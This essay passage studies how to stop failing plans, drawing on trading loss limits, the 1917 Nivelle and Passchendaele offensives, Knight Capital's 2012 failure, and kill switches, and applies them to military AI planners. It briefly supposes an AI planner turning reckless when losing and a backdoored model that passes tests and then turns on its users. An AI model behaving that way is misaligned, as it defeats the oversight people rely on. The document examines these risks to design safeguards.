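A better approach is to judge a plan against its own forecasts, as a drawdown limit does with a trading strategy, because this requires no market price. Before the operation starts, the planning system has to specify the losses and progress it expects by each date.

Allied leaders used part of this method in 1943. The bombing had to weaken the German air force before the invasion of France, then planned for 1 May 1944, so they judged it against a timetable. In December, Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force, reported that the bombing was three months behind schedule. Some of the earlier targets were easy to check. For example, the US Eighth Air Force was supposed to have 1,068 bombers by 15 August 1943 but had 921, including 105 on loan to North Africa.

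The forecasts of losses were less useful. *Implementing New Strategy in Combat* (de Jong, 2012) quotes the American air plan of September 1942, which stated that bombers could penetrate German defences without losses that would prevent a sustained offensive. The same plan warned that initial losses might be "heavy and apparently prohibitive". It gave no figure for "heavy" and no date for the end of the "initial" period, so almost any early loss was consistent with it.

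Arthur Harris, who led the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command, was more specific. In November 1943 he told Churchill that if the Americans joined in, they could wreck Berlin with the loss of 400 to 500 aircraft, and Germany would lose the war. He then tried to do it with Bomber Command alone. Because of cloud, reconnaissance aircraft photographed the results only twice before the middle of February, but Harris could count his own losses. *Attrition over the Reich* gives monthly figures for night raids on all targets, which add up to 332 aircraft lost by the end of December and 646 by the end of January. A supervisor who held Harris to his own estimate would have demanded a review in January. Harris continued until late March, when the total had reached 1,128 and Germany was still fighting.

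An AI planning system could supply much more detailed forecasts. For the invented attack on the port 60 km away, the staff might run the plan thousands of times in a simulator and record the losses and distance covered on three dates. They would then set limits so that only one run in ten crosses any of them.

| End of | Vehicles lost: typical / limit | Distance advanced: typical / limit |
|---|---|---|
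| Day 3 | 70 / 120 | 5 km / 1 km |
| Day 7 | 110 / 170 | 25 km / 12 km |
| Day 14 | 140 / 220 | 60 km / 35 km |

The staff need to set the six limits together. If each limit had an independent one-in-ten chance of a false alarm, a sound plan would cross at least one 47% of the time.

Suppose the force has lost 105 vehicles and advanced 2 km by the end of day 3. A fixed limit of 100 vehicles would have stopped the attack, but the results are within the forecast, so it continues. By the end of day 7 the force has lost 190 vehicles and advanced only 8 km, and it has crossed both limits.

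The breach is much stronger evidence than the early losses were. If one in ten successful offensives and half of failed ones would breach these limits, the chance of success drops from 60% to 23%. That figure is rough because the staff have to guess how often failing offensives breach the limits. They can't simply ask the planning system whether to continue, since its forecast for day 14 relies on the same picture of the enemy that has just proved wrong.

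However, a missed forecast is stronger evidence against the forecaster than against the plan. The enemy may have thrown all its reserves into the first line, which would explain the slow advance but also leave the road to the port open. In the air war, Eaker's forecast of losses below 4% was badly wrong and the bombing fell months behind schedule, yet the Allies won control of the air before they invaded Normandy. They did so after replacing the failed assumption and giving the bombers long-range escorts. After a breach, the staff should therefore look for evidence from outside the planning system, for example by sending aircraft to find out whether the enemy still has reserves behind the line.

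This method encourages vague forecasts or overestimates of losses. A system that predicted the loss of 400 vehicles would almost never breach its limit. Fund managers have less room to do this, because a low promised Sharpe ratio deters investors. Commanders can create the same pressure by using the forecasts to choose between plans, preferring one expected to lose 140 vehicles to one expected to lose 400. They also have to keep the original forecast, just as investors have to record the promised ratio.

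The enemy can also exploit a loss limit. If the Germans had known the Eighth Air Force would halt after losing 20% of a force in one day, they would have had good reason to save their fighters for a single large battle. A military limit should therefore stay secret, but then fewer people will know when a commander has ignored it.

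## Making sure the limit is obeyed

A loss limit protects nobody if the people who set it waive it when the loss occurs. The person running a failing strategy nearly always wants more time, and the people who could refuse may have reasons to agree. Some investment firms deal with this by fixing the penalty in advance and having someone else impose it. In 1917 the French and British armies each began a major offensive that was supposed to stop if it failed, and each continued long after it had failed.

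### Two fixed losses

Multistrategy hedge funds divide their capital among many small teams that trade separately. Millennium, one of the largest, is known for its strict loss limits. A Millennium manager with $1 billion loses control of half of it after losing $50 million, and will probably lose the job after losing $75 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by eFinancialCareers, a jobs and news site. Some rivals leave more room for judgement. eFinancialCareers' *Hedge fund Millennium spells out why zombie portfolio managers exist* reports that Balyasny claims to be more willing to discuss losses and that Citadel has no strict loss limit.

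Cutting a team's capital at the first limit also makes the firm less likely to dismiss a good team because of bad luck. Suppose a sound team has a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a volatility of 5%, or $50 million a year. In the random-walk model, it has a 13.5% chance of ever falling $50 million below its starting value. If the firm then permanently halves the team's capital, its gains and losses halve too, and the chance of losing another $25 million is again 13.5%, so the firm would dismiss about 1.8% of such teams. If it left the capital unchanged until the loss reached $75 million, it would dismiss about 5%. Recovery is slow after the cut, however, because the team has to earn 10% on its reduced capital to win back $50 million.

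The firm's central risk staff can enforce these limits because the teams trade through the firm's own accounts. The staff see each day's losses and can shrink a team's positions without its consent. They may also do this before a team reaches its limit, which is much less dangerous than having discretion to let a losing team continue. eFinancialCareers describes a Millennium manager named Curtice, who reportedly began with $2 billion and had $1.5 billion after falling out of favour. Under the reported rule he could have lost $100 million before any cut, but Bloomberg's account implies that he had less room than that.

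Millennium can be strict because it has hundreds of teams. If it dismisses a good manager by mistake, it can give the money to another. A government with one army and one offensive cannot do that, so its leaders will be under far more pressure to make an exception.

### Why the risk manager needs separate pay

Suppose a trader receives 15% of any profit for the year and pays nothing towards a loss. In November the trader is down $40 million and proposes a trade with equal chances of winning or losing $60 million. On average the trade is worth nothing to the firm. But it gives the trader, who would otherwise get no bonus, an even chance of finishing the year $20 million ahead and collecting $3 million. A risk manager whose own bonus is a tenth of the trader's would gain $150,000 on average by approving the trade.

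The firm should therefore not tie its risk managers' pay to the profits of the traders they supervise. European Union banking rules require this for staff in control functions. Risk managers also need a separate line of command, since a trader's boss may share the trader's bonus or have recommended the strategy.

The British bank Barings neglected a similar separation and failed in 1995. Nick Leeson, its trader in Singapore, also ran the office that recorded and settled his trades, so he could hide losses in a spare account. He kept enlarging his positions to try to win the money back, and lost about £830 million, more than the bank's capital.

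### Gambling for resurrection

Economists call behaviour like Leeson's gambling for resurrection. Someone who expects dismissal for a loss has little more to fear from a bigger one, so a long shot becomes attractive. Suppose a manager is down $70 million and will be dismissed at $75 million. A bet that wins $70 million one time in four and otherwise loses $70 million costs the firm $35 million on average, but it gives the manager a 25% chance of survival. A dismissal threshold can therefore encourage the reckless bets it is meant to punish, unless the firm also limits their size. Millennium's first cut helps because it halves the manager's capital before the manager becomes desperate.

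Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied the idea to war. In their formal model, a head of state wants to stay in office and knows much more than the constituency, such as the voters, about whether a foreign intervention is worthwhile. Much like an investor in a black-box strategy, the constituency cannot check the leader's reasons, so it judges by results and removes leaders whose wars turn out badly.

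The threat of removal discourages leaders from starting reckless wars. But once a war is going badly, it also gives them a reason to keep fighting, because making peace means losing office. If another year of fighting has a 10% chance of victory and a 90% chance of a worse defeat, a leader who would lose office after any defeat gains by continuing. A constituency that judges by results alone cannot fully solve both problems, because forgiving leaders who end losing wars would do less to deter them from starting bad ones.

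One objection is that leaders may suffer more from a large defeat than from a small one. A president who might lose an election after a compromise peace, but go to prison after a total collapse, has good reason to accept the compromise. Secrecy may also matter less than the model suggests, because a leader who can choose riskier operations has the same temptation when everyone is watching, provided that nobody can step in before the gamble is over. For historians, the hardest problem is that a leader who sincerely expects to win will act just like one who is gambling. A fixed limit is useful against both, because the supervisor doesn't have to decide which kind of leader is asking for more time.

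Training that treats all defeats as equally bad can make an AI planning system take bigger risks when it is losing, much as a leader might who fears losing office. Programs trained this way to play the board game Go have a reputation for wild moves when they fall behind. A military system trained this way might become more reckless as its plan failed, just when a commander was deciding whether to let it continue.

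### Nivelle's 48 hours

General Robert Nivelle took command of the French army in December 1916, after two successful attacks at Verdun. He proposed to break through the German lines on the river Aisne and promised to call off the attack if it had not succeeded within about 48 hours. In January he also agreed with Field Marshal Douglas Haig, the British commander in France, that the British could move their forces north for an offensive in Flanders if there was no breakthrough.

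The French attacked on 16 April 1917. Cowan's *Holding Out* cites the German official history's judgement that the breakthrough had clearly failed by that evening. Nivelle's deadline passed on 18 April, but the offensive went on for about three more weeks, until 9 May. Faulkner's *Passchendaele* puts French losses at 120,000 men in the first five days, and a common estimate for the whole offensive is 187,000. The mutinies that followed directly involved about 40,000 men and affected 68 divisions. The government dismissed Nivelle in mid-May.

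Nivelle's promise had a clear deadline, but he was the one who judged whether he had kept it. When the breakthrough failed, he continued with the smaller aim of taking the high ground above the Aisne. Ministers had doubted the plan before it began, and Nivelle had offered to resign. They kept him on, so stopping him would have meant admitting within days that they had made a mistake. The British were also committed, because they were attacking at Arras in support. According to *Passchendaele, October-November 1917*, a chapter of the Canadian official history, French and British commanders agreed as late as 3 May that the French should continue on the Aisne if possible.

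Historians disagree about how bad the results were. Cowan describes tactical gains that bore no relation to the casualties or to Nivelle's aims. Others point out that the French took as much ground as in some of their earlier offensives, and that Nivelle's extravagant promise made an ordinary failure look like a catastrophe. Either way, there was no breakthrough in 48 hours. Nivelle's record at Verdun had encouraged people to trust him, much as the reputation of Long-Term Capital Management's partners later encouraged its lenders. But two attacks on narrow fronts were little evidence of how an offensive on this scale would go.

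Nivelle's failure also made the next offensive harder to stop. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, had backed Nivelle, and Haig's standing rose as Nivelle's fell. Terraine's *Lloyd George's Expedients, Part II* quotes a letter Lord Esher sent Haig from Paris on 21 April: "For the moment, I do not think you could do wrong."

### The condition on Haig's offensive

Haig wanted to attack from Ypres in Belgium, drive the Germans off the ridge to the east and then capture the ports of Ostend and Zeebrugge, which German submarines were using. A committee of five ministers heard his case in June. According to the Canadian history, three of them, including Lloyd George, remained hostile but hesitated to overrule the generals on strategy, so they let preparations continue.

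Ministers gave what *The Horror of Passchendaele* (2012) calls "reluctant and conditional assent", but accounts of the condition differ. According to WW2 Weapons' *Diary July 20, 1917*, Haig had to call off the offensive if progress was unsatisfactory. Weapons and Warfare reports that Lloyd George insisted on approving only the first step and having later ones referred back to the War Cabinet. The Canadian history describes a proviso that Haig must be ready to send guns and troops to Italy if the offensive failed. None of these versions includes a distance, a casualty figure or a date. Haig protested at the lack of confidence, and on 25 July, six days before the attack, the War Cabinet promised him its "whole-hearted support".

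The fighting lasted 103 days, from 31 July to 10 November. The Canadian history shows several points at which someone could have stopped it:

| Date in 1917 | Situation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August | 31,850 casualties for an advance of at most 3,000 yards; the assault divisions less than halfway to their first-day objectives | Haig reports "highly satisfactory" fighting |
| End of August | 68,000 casualties in four weeks; the wettest August in four years | Haig gives the main role to another army, under General Plumer |
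| 4 September | Lloyd George proposes to limit operations and support Italy | The offensive continues |
| 7 October | Heavy mud; both of Haig's army commanders favour closing down | Haig continues |
| 10 November | The village of Passchendaele taken; British divisions going to Italy | The offensive ends |

The British gained about four and a half miles and never reached the ports. The British official historian counted 244,897 British casualties, more than 70% of them after the first four weeks. The British lost almost 7,000 men for hardly any ground in the attack of 9 October, two days after the army commanders gave their advice. The Canadian Corps, which took over the attack later that month, had 15,654 casualties.

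A limit based on Haig's own forecast would have been easy to apply. If he had promised to take his first-day objectives within two weeks, the War Cabinet could have halted the offensive in mid-August. But that would have ruled out the best part of the campaign, the two weeks of dry weather in late September and early October when Plumer won three battles and advanced 4,000 yards. Someone looking only at those weeks might have called an August halt a false stop.

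However, success on that scale was not enough to save the original plan. Plumer's army was still seven miles, or about 12,300 yards, from the town of Roulers, one of its intermediate objectives. Even at the rate of that dry fortnight, it would have needed six more weeks to get there, and the ports were much further away. Similarly, a trading strategy can start making money again but too slowly to reach its promised return.

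### Why nobody stopped Haig

Faulkner, a harsh critic of Haig, blames a divided government, a prime minister, Lloyd George, whose coalition was weak, and generals who controlled the information. Haig's intelligence chief, John Charteris, tended to underestimate German strength and overestimate German losses. The War Office's head of intelligence thought the German divisions had lost little of their fighting power. But William Robertson, the government's chief military adviser, joined Haig in arguing for the offensive, so Lloyd George had nobody with comparable authority to argue against them. The situation resembled a bank where traders value their own positions and the risk manager sides with them.

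Lloyd George's eventual remedy was the Supreme War Council, which the British, French and Italian governments created on 7 November, three days before the last attack at Passchendaele began. The council had its own military advisers, and he insisted that no country's chief of staff could serve as one, so that ministers would hear a second opinion.

The aim of the offensive also kept changing. It began as an attempt to clear the coast, turned into a way to wear down the German army, and ended as an effort to secure a drier ridge for the winter. Each new aim gave Haig a reason to continue after the previous one had failed. After the war, he said the weakness of the French army had forced him to keep attacking. But according to the Canadian history, no record from the time shows the French asking him that autumn to continue. In October the French president asked Haig when the operation would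 stop.

Haig may have been gambling for resurrection. Faulkner thinks Haig needed to claim a victory after promising a breakthrough and losing so many men. The Canadian history puts more weight on bad intelligence, which had convinced Haig that German morale was close to breaking. At the end of September he believed the enemy was "tottering". The evidence seems to fit sincere overconfidence at least as well as a desperate gamble.

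Historians also disagree about whether continuing the battle was a mistake. The British official historian estimated German losses at about 400,000, or 1.6 for every British casualty. The Canadian history finds that estimate hard to justify and puts losses at about 202,000 German and 260,000 British, or fewer than 0.8 German losses for each British one. *Passchendaele*, a London Review of Books review of a later history, gives 275,000 British casualties, including 70,000 dead, and at least 200,000 German. Even so, the Canadian history concludes that the battle helped to destroy the German army, which was less able to replace its losses. The German official history admits that the army could not fully replace them.

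The Germans retook all the ground the following spring. Wilson and Prior argue that the devastation was not inevitable, whereas Faulkner writes that nobody could halt what Haig had set in motion. Ministers had the authority to halt the offensive, but they would have had to agree among themselves, overrule their military advisers and perhaps find a new commander. The offensive finally ended because troops were needed elsewhere, especially in Italy, where the Germans and Austrians had broken through in October.

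### Deference to a machine that is usually right

An AI planning system could build a far longer record than Nivelle's. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite good evidence that it is wrong. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted 60% to 80% of automated recommendations, even demonstrably incorrect ones. The rate must vary widely with the task and the time available. But if it held for military plans, and 5 plans in every 100 were badly wrong, human review would catch only one or two of the five.

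The problem dates back to at least March 2003, when an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both of its crew. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. The operators had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to trust the software.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also cite a 2024 review which found that people working with AI can do better than people alone, but they add that this depends on active checking. They fear that officers who habitually defer to a machine will lose the judgement they need to correct it. That seems plausible, since a commander who has not planned an operation unaided for years is poorly prepared to overrule the software in a crisis.

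Deference can also be rational, and rational deference may be harder to correct than laziness. In the invented attack on a port, a breach of the limits lowered the chance of success from 60% to 23%. If the planning system has been right 95% of the time and the commander starts from that figure, the same breach lowers the chance only to 79%, and the commander has a respectable argument for continuing the attack.

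That argument depends on where the 95% comes from. If the system earned it by planning supply convoys, or against a different enemy, it is weak evidence of how the system will perform in a major offensive. The commander should settle the starting figure before the attack, before anyone wants an excuse to continue. If it really is 95%, the staff may reasonably choose looser limits, but they shouldn't wait until the day of the breach to cite the record.

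### Automatic limits and human judgement

An automatic stop also fires when it should not, as many funds' stops did in August 2007. Suppose ten operations breach their limits and four of them would have succeeded. An automatic rule ends all ten, making four false stops. A commander with discretion might let three of the four sound operations continue, but also two of the six failing ones. That makes one false stop and two missed stops, so the commander does better if the two mistakes are equally bad. If a missed stop is twice as bad as a false one, the automatic rule does better, because its errors total 4 and the commander's total 5. A commander who always defers to the machine would let all ten continue, making six missed stops.

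Nobody knows these numbers for AI-planned operations, but militaries could collect them in exercises. A headquarters could record every breach, who chose to continue, the reasons given and what happened next. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend similar records of command decisions. Within a few years, such records might show whether commanders who override a limit can tell sound plans from failing ones.

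Until then, a reasonable compromise is to make only the first response automatic, like Millennium's first cut. When an offensive breaches its limit, headquarters would stop releasing reserves and assigning new missions, while units already fighting could still defend themselves. To go further, the commander would need fresh approval from a superior who had not endorsed the plan, advised by staff whose promotion did not depend on its success. Those staff would need their own sources of intelligence. A second AI system would add little if it had learned from the same data and made the same mistakes.

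Requiring fresh approval would also change what happens when leaders cannot agree. In 1917 the British government was too divided to stop Haig, so he continued. If his authority had lapsed on 31 August, the same divisions might have kept ministers from renewing it. The rule could still fail if ministers approved every renewal as readily as they had given their support on 25 July. It would work better if the superior had another use for the troops, as Lloyd George did in Italy. But a superior who wants the troops elsewhere may be too quick to call a sound plan a failure.

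## Building a switch that stops everything at once

A kill switch is meant for a system that is doing something nobody intended, such as sending the same order thousands of times, whereas a loss limit is meant for a strategy that runs as designed but may have stopped working. Supervisors can use the switch without waiting for a loss, because the fault is visible in the orders, but they may have only seconds or minutes to act.

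Pausing a healthy trading system for an hour also usually costs little, whereas stopping a sound strategy can mean giving up years of returns. Suppose a pause costs a firm $1 million in lost business, while a real fault would cost it $10 million a minute, roughly the rate at which the American broker Knight Capital lost money on 1 August 2012. If the fault would take ten minutes to find, pausing saves $100 million when the fault is real, so the firm should pause whenever the chance of a fault is above 1%. A firm can therefore use its kill switch on slight suspicion, but it should not set a drawdown limit to trigger so easily.

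### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router only had to buy or sell as many shares as the customers had asked for. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the router's failure back nine years.

In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function of the router, but left the code on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more small orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 the firm wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would open on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power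 Peg on, a yes-or-no marker on an order.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On that server, the flag still switched on Power Peg.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth had no working counter, so it kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies.

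Senior staff saw a large position building in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the router. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Some strategies in one of Knight's trading groups shut down automatically when they reached a loss limit, so the firm knew how to build such a control, but it had not put one on the router. It also had no written procedure for disconnecting a faulty system.

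Knight's technology staff therefore looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they took the natural first step of undoing the latest change, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders were still arriving with the flag, which now switched on Power Peg on those servers too. If the staff had disconnected the router first, the same mistake would not have caused any extra trades.

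By the time the orders stopped, Knight had unwanted purchases of about $3.5 billion and unwanted short sales of about $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on them, or about 7% of the total. If the positions had grown at a steady rate, stopping earlier would have had these results:

| Time until the router stops | Unwanted positions | Loss at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $12 million | $0.9 million |
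| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The early figures are probably too high, because the attempted repair made more servers faulty partway through. Even so, at the average rate the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second, so only an automatic control could have enforced the limit. But a person with authority to disconnect the router could have prevented almost 90% of the loss by acting within five minutes.

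According to the SEC, Knight lacked a very simple control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. The firm fixed that system but did not consider whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### What the rules require

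Knight had broken the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block obviously wrong orders, duplicates, and orders above preset credit or capital limits. A broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. A block on orders above a capital limit works like an automatic off switch, although the rule does not explicitly require a kill switch.

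European rules are more explicit. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires trading firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. They must also know which program and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so that they can stop one without stopping the rest. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, clarified in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm can use several switches and procedures instead of a single button, provided that one decision can withdraw every order at once.

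Other parts of RTS 6 address failures like Knight's more directly. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must shut down until a designated person turns it back on. Alerts must appear within five seconds, and someone independent of the trader must be watching for them.

A firm may also lose its connection to an exchange while its orders are still open there. Suppose it has offered 10,000 shares at $100 when the link fails. If the market price rises to $101, other traders will buy at the old price, and the firm will have sold its shares for $10,000 less than they are worth. Many exchanges therefore offer cancel-on-disconnect. The firm's computer sends a brief signal every few seconds, and if the signals stop, the exchange cancels the firm's open orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a similar but slower safeguard,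 in which a trading venue must be able to cancel a firm's unexecuted orders if the firm asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

Britain kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and in 2025 its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) checked how ten trading firms were applying it. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. But some had not made clear who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff barely understood how they worked. Knight's controls failed partly for organisational reasons like these. The FCA required formal attestations from two firms to make sure they improved, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

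The EU's latest guidance follows a sudden fall in Nordic share prices in May 2022. A Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares had entered $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of the order, but an algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is not binding, distinguishes soft blocks, which a trader may override, from hard blocks, which a trader may not. Firms must have hard blocks, and traders should not be able to evade them by splitting a large order into smaller ones. Under the guidance, firms should compare the total of the small orders with the customer's original order to catch a program stuck in a loop, a check that would have stopped Knight's router. The briefing also describes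 retesting a system after any change to its kill switch as good practice.

Problems with trading controls have continued. In November 2026, the FCA's *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026) listed algorithmic trading controls as a key area for making banks more resilient. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the regulator had found failures that led to undetected gaps in monitoring and to unintended trading positions.

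Supervisors also doubt that people can keep up with AI agents. In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) urges central banks to adapt quickly to such systems. Seers (2026) quotes Breeden as saying that relying on a human to approve every action "is unlikely to be realistic", and reports that the Bank is considering switches that would halt a whole market.

A kill switch based on limits can also miss a system that goes wrong gradually. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, point out that trading controls restrict what a system may do but do not show whether the way it makes decisions has drifted since the firm approved it. They propose a switch triggered by signals of low confidence inside the model, rather than by the confidence the model reports. That might catch a problem before any order breaks a limit.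 But a model can be confident and wrong, and outside supervisors may not have access to its internal signals, in which case they would still have to rely on loss limits and on comparing each year's returns with earlier ones.

### Why a switch leaves positions open

A kill switch cancels orders that nobody has accepted yet. Once another trader accepts an order, it becomes a contract that neither side can cancel alone. To get rid of shares it has already bought, the firm must send orders to sell them, but the switch blocks new orders.

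A switch that also closed every position would be risky. Knight would have had to sell $3.5 billion of shares and buy back $3.15 billion, possibly through the same faulty router. In 37 stocks, its unwanted trades had made up more than half of the trading while prices moved by more than 10%, so another rush of orders could have done as much damage again. Staff also needed time to work out which positions were mistakes, because the account held trades from several sources.

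The open positions can still lose money while the firm decides what to do. Knight's purchases and short sales nearly balanced, so a 1% fall in all share prices would have cost it only about $3.5 million. But it could still lose money if the shares it had pushed up fell back or the shares it had pushed down recovered. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to have a separate plan for managing open positions and to be able to shut down a trading system without disrupting the market. Firms must test these arrangements every year.

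### Who can switch off military AI

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles apply to planning software as well as weapons. A more detailed policy, Directive 3000.09, sets out how the Pentagon reviews and tests autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, argues that the directive does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action for a commander. Policymakers have paid such systems little attention because a human still makes the final decision, but the software shapes the options that human sees. The paper recommends that the directive require that a named person be accountable for each engagement involving such a system and that humans carefully review every target it generates.

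A commander can switch off an advisory tool by ignoring it if it suggests one plan a week, but that is much harder when it produces a target every few minutes for an overworked staff. Wider rules could, however, burden a lot of harmless office software.

Financial regulators draw a similar line. Under ESMA's guidance, a program that only points out an investment opportunity to a trader falls outside the rules on algorithmic trading. The rules apply if the program sets the time, price or size of an order, even if a trader approves the order before it goes out. By that test, the directive would cover a planning system that chooses the target and time of a strike, even if an officer signs each order. The test would also cover a timetable for supply trucks if applied to every military order, so it would be sensible to limit the test to orders to use force.

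### Deciding when to use the switch

Staff at Knight knew what correct behaviour looked like, because the router was supposed to trade as many shares as customers had ordered. With an opaque military plan, a strange order may be a fault or the best move. If the software turns a brigade around, the commander can't tell which from the order alone.

A military switch therefore needs triggers that depend only on what the staff can count. Suppose a commander has approved 40 strikes within a marked area. A separate, simple program could check each order before it reaches a unit and block the 41st strike, any strike outside the area and any repeat of an earlier strike. Someone who did not write the plan should control the limits, and the program should keep a running total across requests so that splitting a large request does not bypass the cap.

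This program should not run inside the planning software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an enemy could tamper with an AI model so that it behaves normally in tests and turns against its users later. Such a model could not be trusted to obey an instruction to stop. The military also needs to be able to shut off the planning software without the supplier's help, as ESMA expects of trading firms that use outside software.

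Pausing a whole offensive does much more harm than blocking one suspicious strike, which usually does little. Suppose an attack has a 60% chance of success if the planning system is sound and a 10% chance if it is faulty. A six-hour pause would let staff find and fix any fault, but it would also let the enemy bring up reserves, so the chance of success would be 40% whether or not the system had been faulty. The pause is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 40%. The threshold in the trading example was 1%, so commanders would need far stronger evidence of a fault than traders do before stopping everything.

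### Bombers that turned back unless ordered on

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) distinguishes systems that stop after each task and wait for approval from those that continue until somebody halts them. The damage from a fault depends on how dangerous the task is and how long a person takes to correct it. Knight's router was the second kind of system, and people took 45 minutes to halt it.

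America's nuclear bombers used the safer arrangement from the late 1950s. They could take off on a warning of attack and fly towards the Soviet Union, but had to turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue. A bomber would come home if the warning was false or its radio failed, so commanders could respond to an uncertain warning without starting a war.

Cancel-on-disconnect works on the same principle, since losing contact triggers a stop. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 similarly barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from choosing new targets for themselves if they lost contact with their operators.

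The exchange can cancel a disconnected firm's orders because they are already on the exchange's computers. A bomber crew that had lost contact had to turn back themselves. The crew were trained and understood the rule, but a drone needs reliable onboard software to do the same.

The rule meant that an enemy could prevent the attack by blocking the radio message, so the United States built several ways of sending the order, including transmitters carried on rockets. British missile submarines carry sealed letters with the prime minister's instructions in case an attack destroys the government and no order can arrive. Whether silence should mean stop or continue depends on which mistake would be worse. For a nuclear attack based on an uncertain warning, the case for stopping is very strong.

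### Jamming, missiles in flight and troops in the field

Jamming is routine in conventional war. If every drone turned back when it lost contact, a defender with enough jammers could end an air attack without firing a shot. The problem is smaller for exchanges, because broken connections are usually accidents and a missed hour of trading seldom ruins a firm.

A compromise is to let a unit that loses contact finish what a human has already approved, but start nothing new. A drone sent to destroy a particular bridge could continue to the bridge, while one searching an area for targets would return. A unit's authority to attack could also expire unless headquarters renews it, for example every six hours. Ten minutes of jamming would then change nothing, but a unit that had heard nothing for six hours would stop attacking and only defend itself. A longer period makes the unit harder to disrupt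 by jamming, but also lets a faulty plan run longer.

The enemy may also try to use the switch by forging an order to stop, which could be as useful to them as a jammer. Units therefore need a way to confirm that the order is real, as the bomber crews did with the order to attack. Each extra check delays the stop and gives a faulty system more time to do damage.

Even a genuine stop order that arrives at once comes too late for some weapons, just as it does for completed trades. A long-range nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target, and nobody can recall it after launch. Some cruise missiles can accept a new target in flight, but artillery shells and most rockets cannot.

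A faster campaign has more of these weapons in the air at any moment. On the first day of the Iran campaign, American forces struck a target about every 86 seconds. If each strike had used a missile that flew for 40 minutes and could not be recalled, about 28 would have been in flight when somebody pressed the switch. Launching half as many missiles an hour would halve that number, so the main safeguard for such weapons has to be the cap on launches.

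Stopping ground troops is harder still. Suppose someone switches off the planning software 30 hours into the northern offensive, when two brigades have crossed a river and their fuel is on the road behind them. The brigades have no orders beyond the last ones they received. Officers who understand a plan can improvise when it breaks down. If they can't follow its reasoning, they don't know whether the brigade at a crossroads is guarding the fuel or drawing the enemy away from the main attack. Holding still might be the worst choice, and withdrawing may bring heavier losses than the fighting so far.

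Commanders could prepare for this as RTS 6 requires firms to prepare for open positions. Before each stage of the offensive, human staff would write a simple fallback plan for where each unit should go if the software stops, which routes it should use and who will supply its fuel. The fallback might be worse than the AI system's plan, but the officers carrying it out would understand it. If the staff could not write a workable fallback, that would be a strong reason not to begin the stage.

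Returning to an earlier version of the planning software instead of stopping it can be dangerous, as Knight's failed repair showed. An older version that passed its tests before the battle may still misread orders or data created by the newer one, so staff would have to test it with current data before relying on it. They should also switch off the software without warning during exercises to see whether units can carry on without it.

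## The cost of stopping halfway

Stopping a failing plan can be more dangerous than continuing it. An army that retreats under fire, for example, may lose more men than it lost while advancing. A supervisor should therefore let a plan continue if the expected value of going on is higher than the value of stopping now, after subtracting the losses that stopping would cause.

### The odds that justify going on

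Suppose the government values success at 100 and failure at −200, on whatever scale it uses. If the chance of success is p, the expected value of going on is 100p − 200(1 − p), or 300p − 200. If the government values stopping at −60, the two choices are equally good when p is 140/300, or about 47%. If it values stopping at −10, the break-even chance rises to 190/300, or about 63%.

| Exit cost | Chance of success needed to continue |
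|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 60 | 47% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 200 | 0% |

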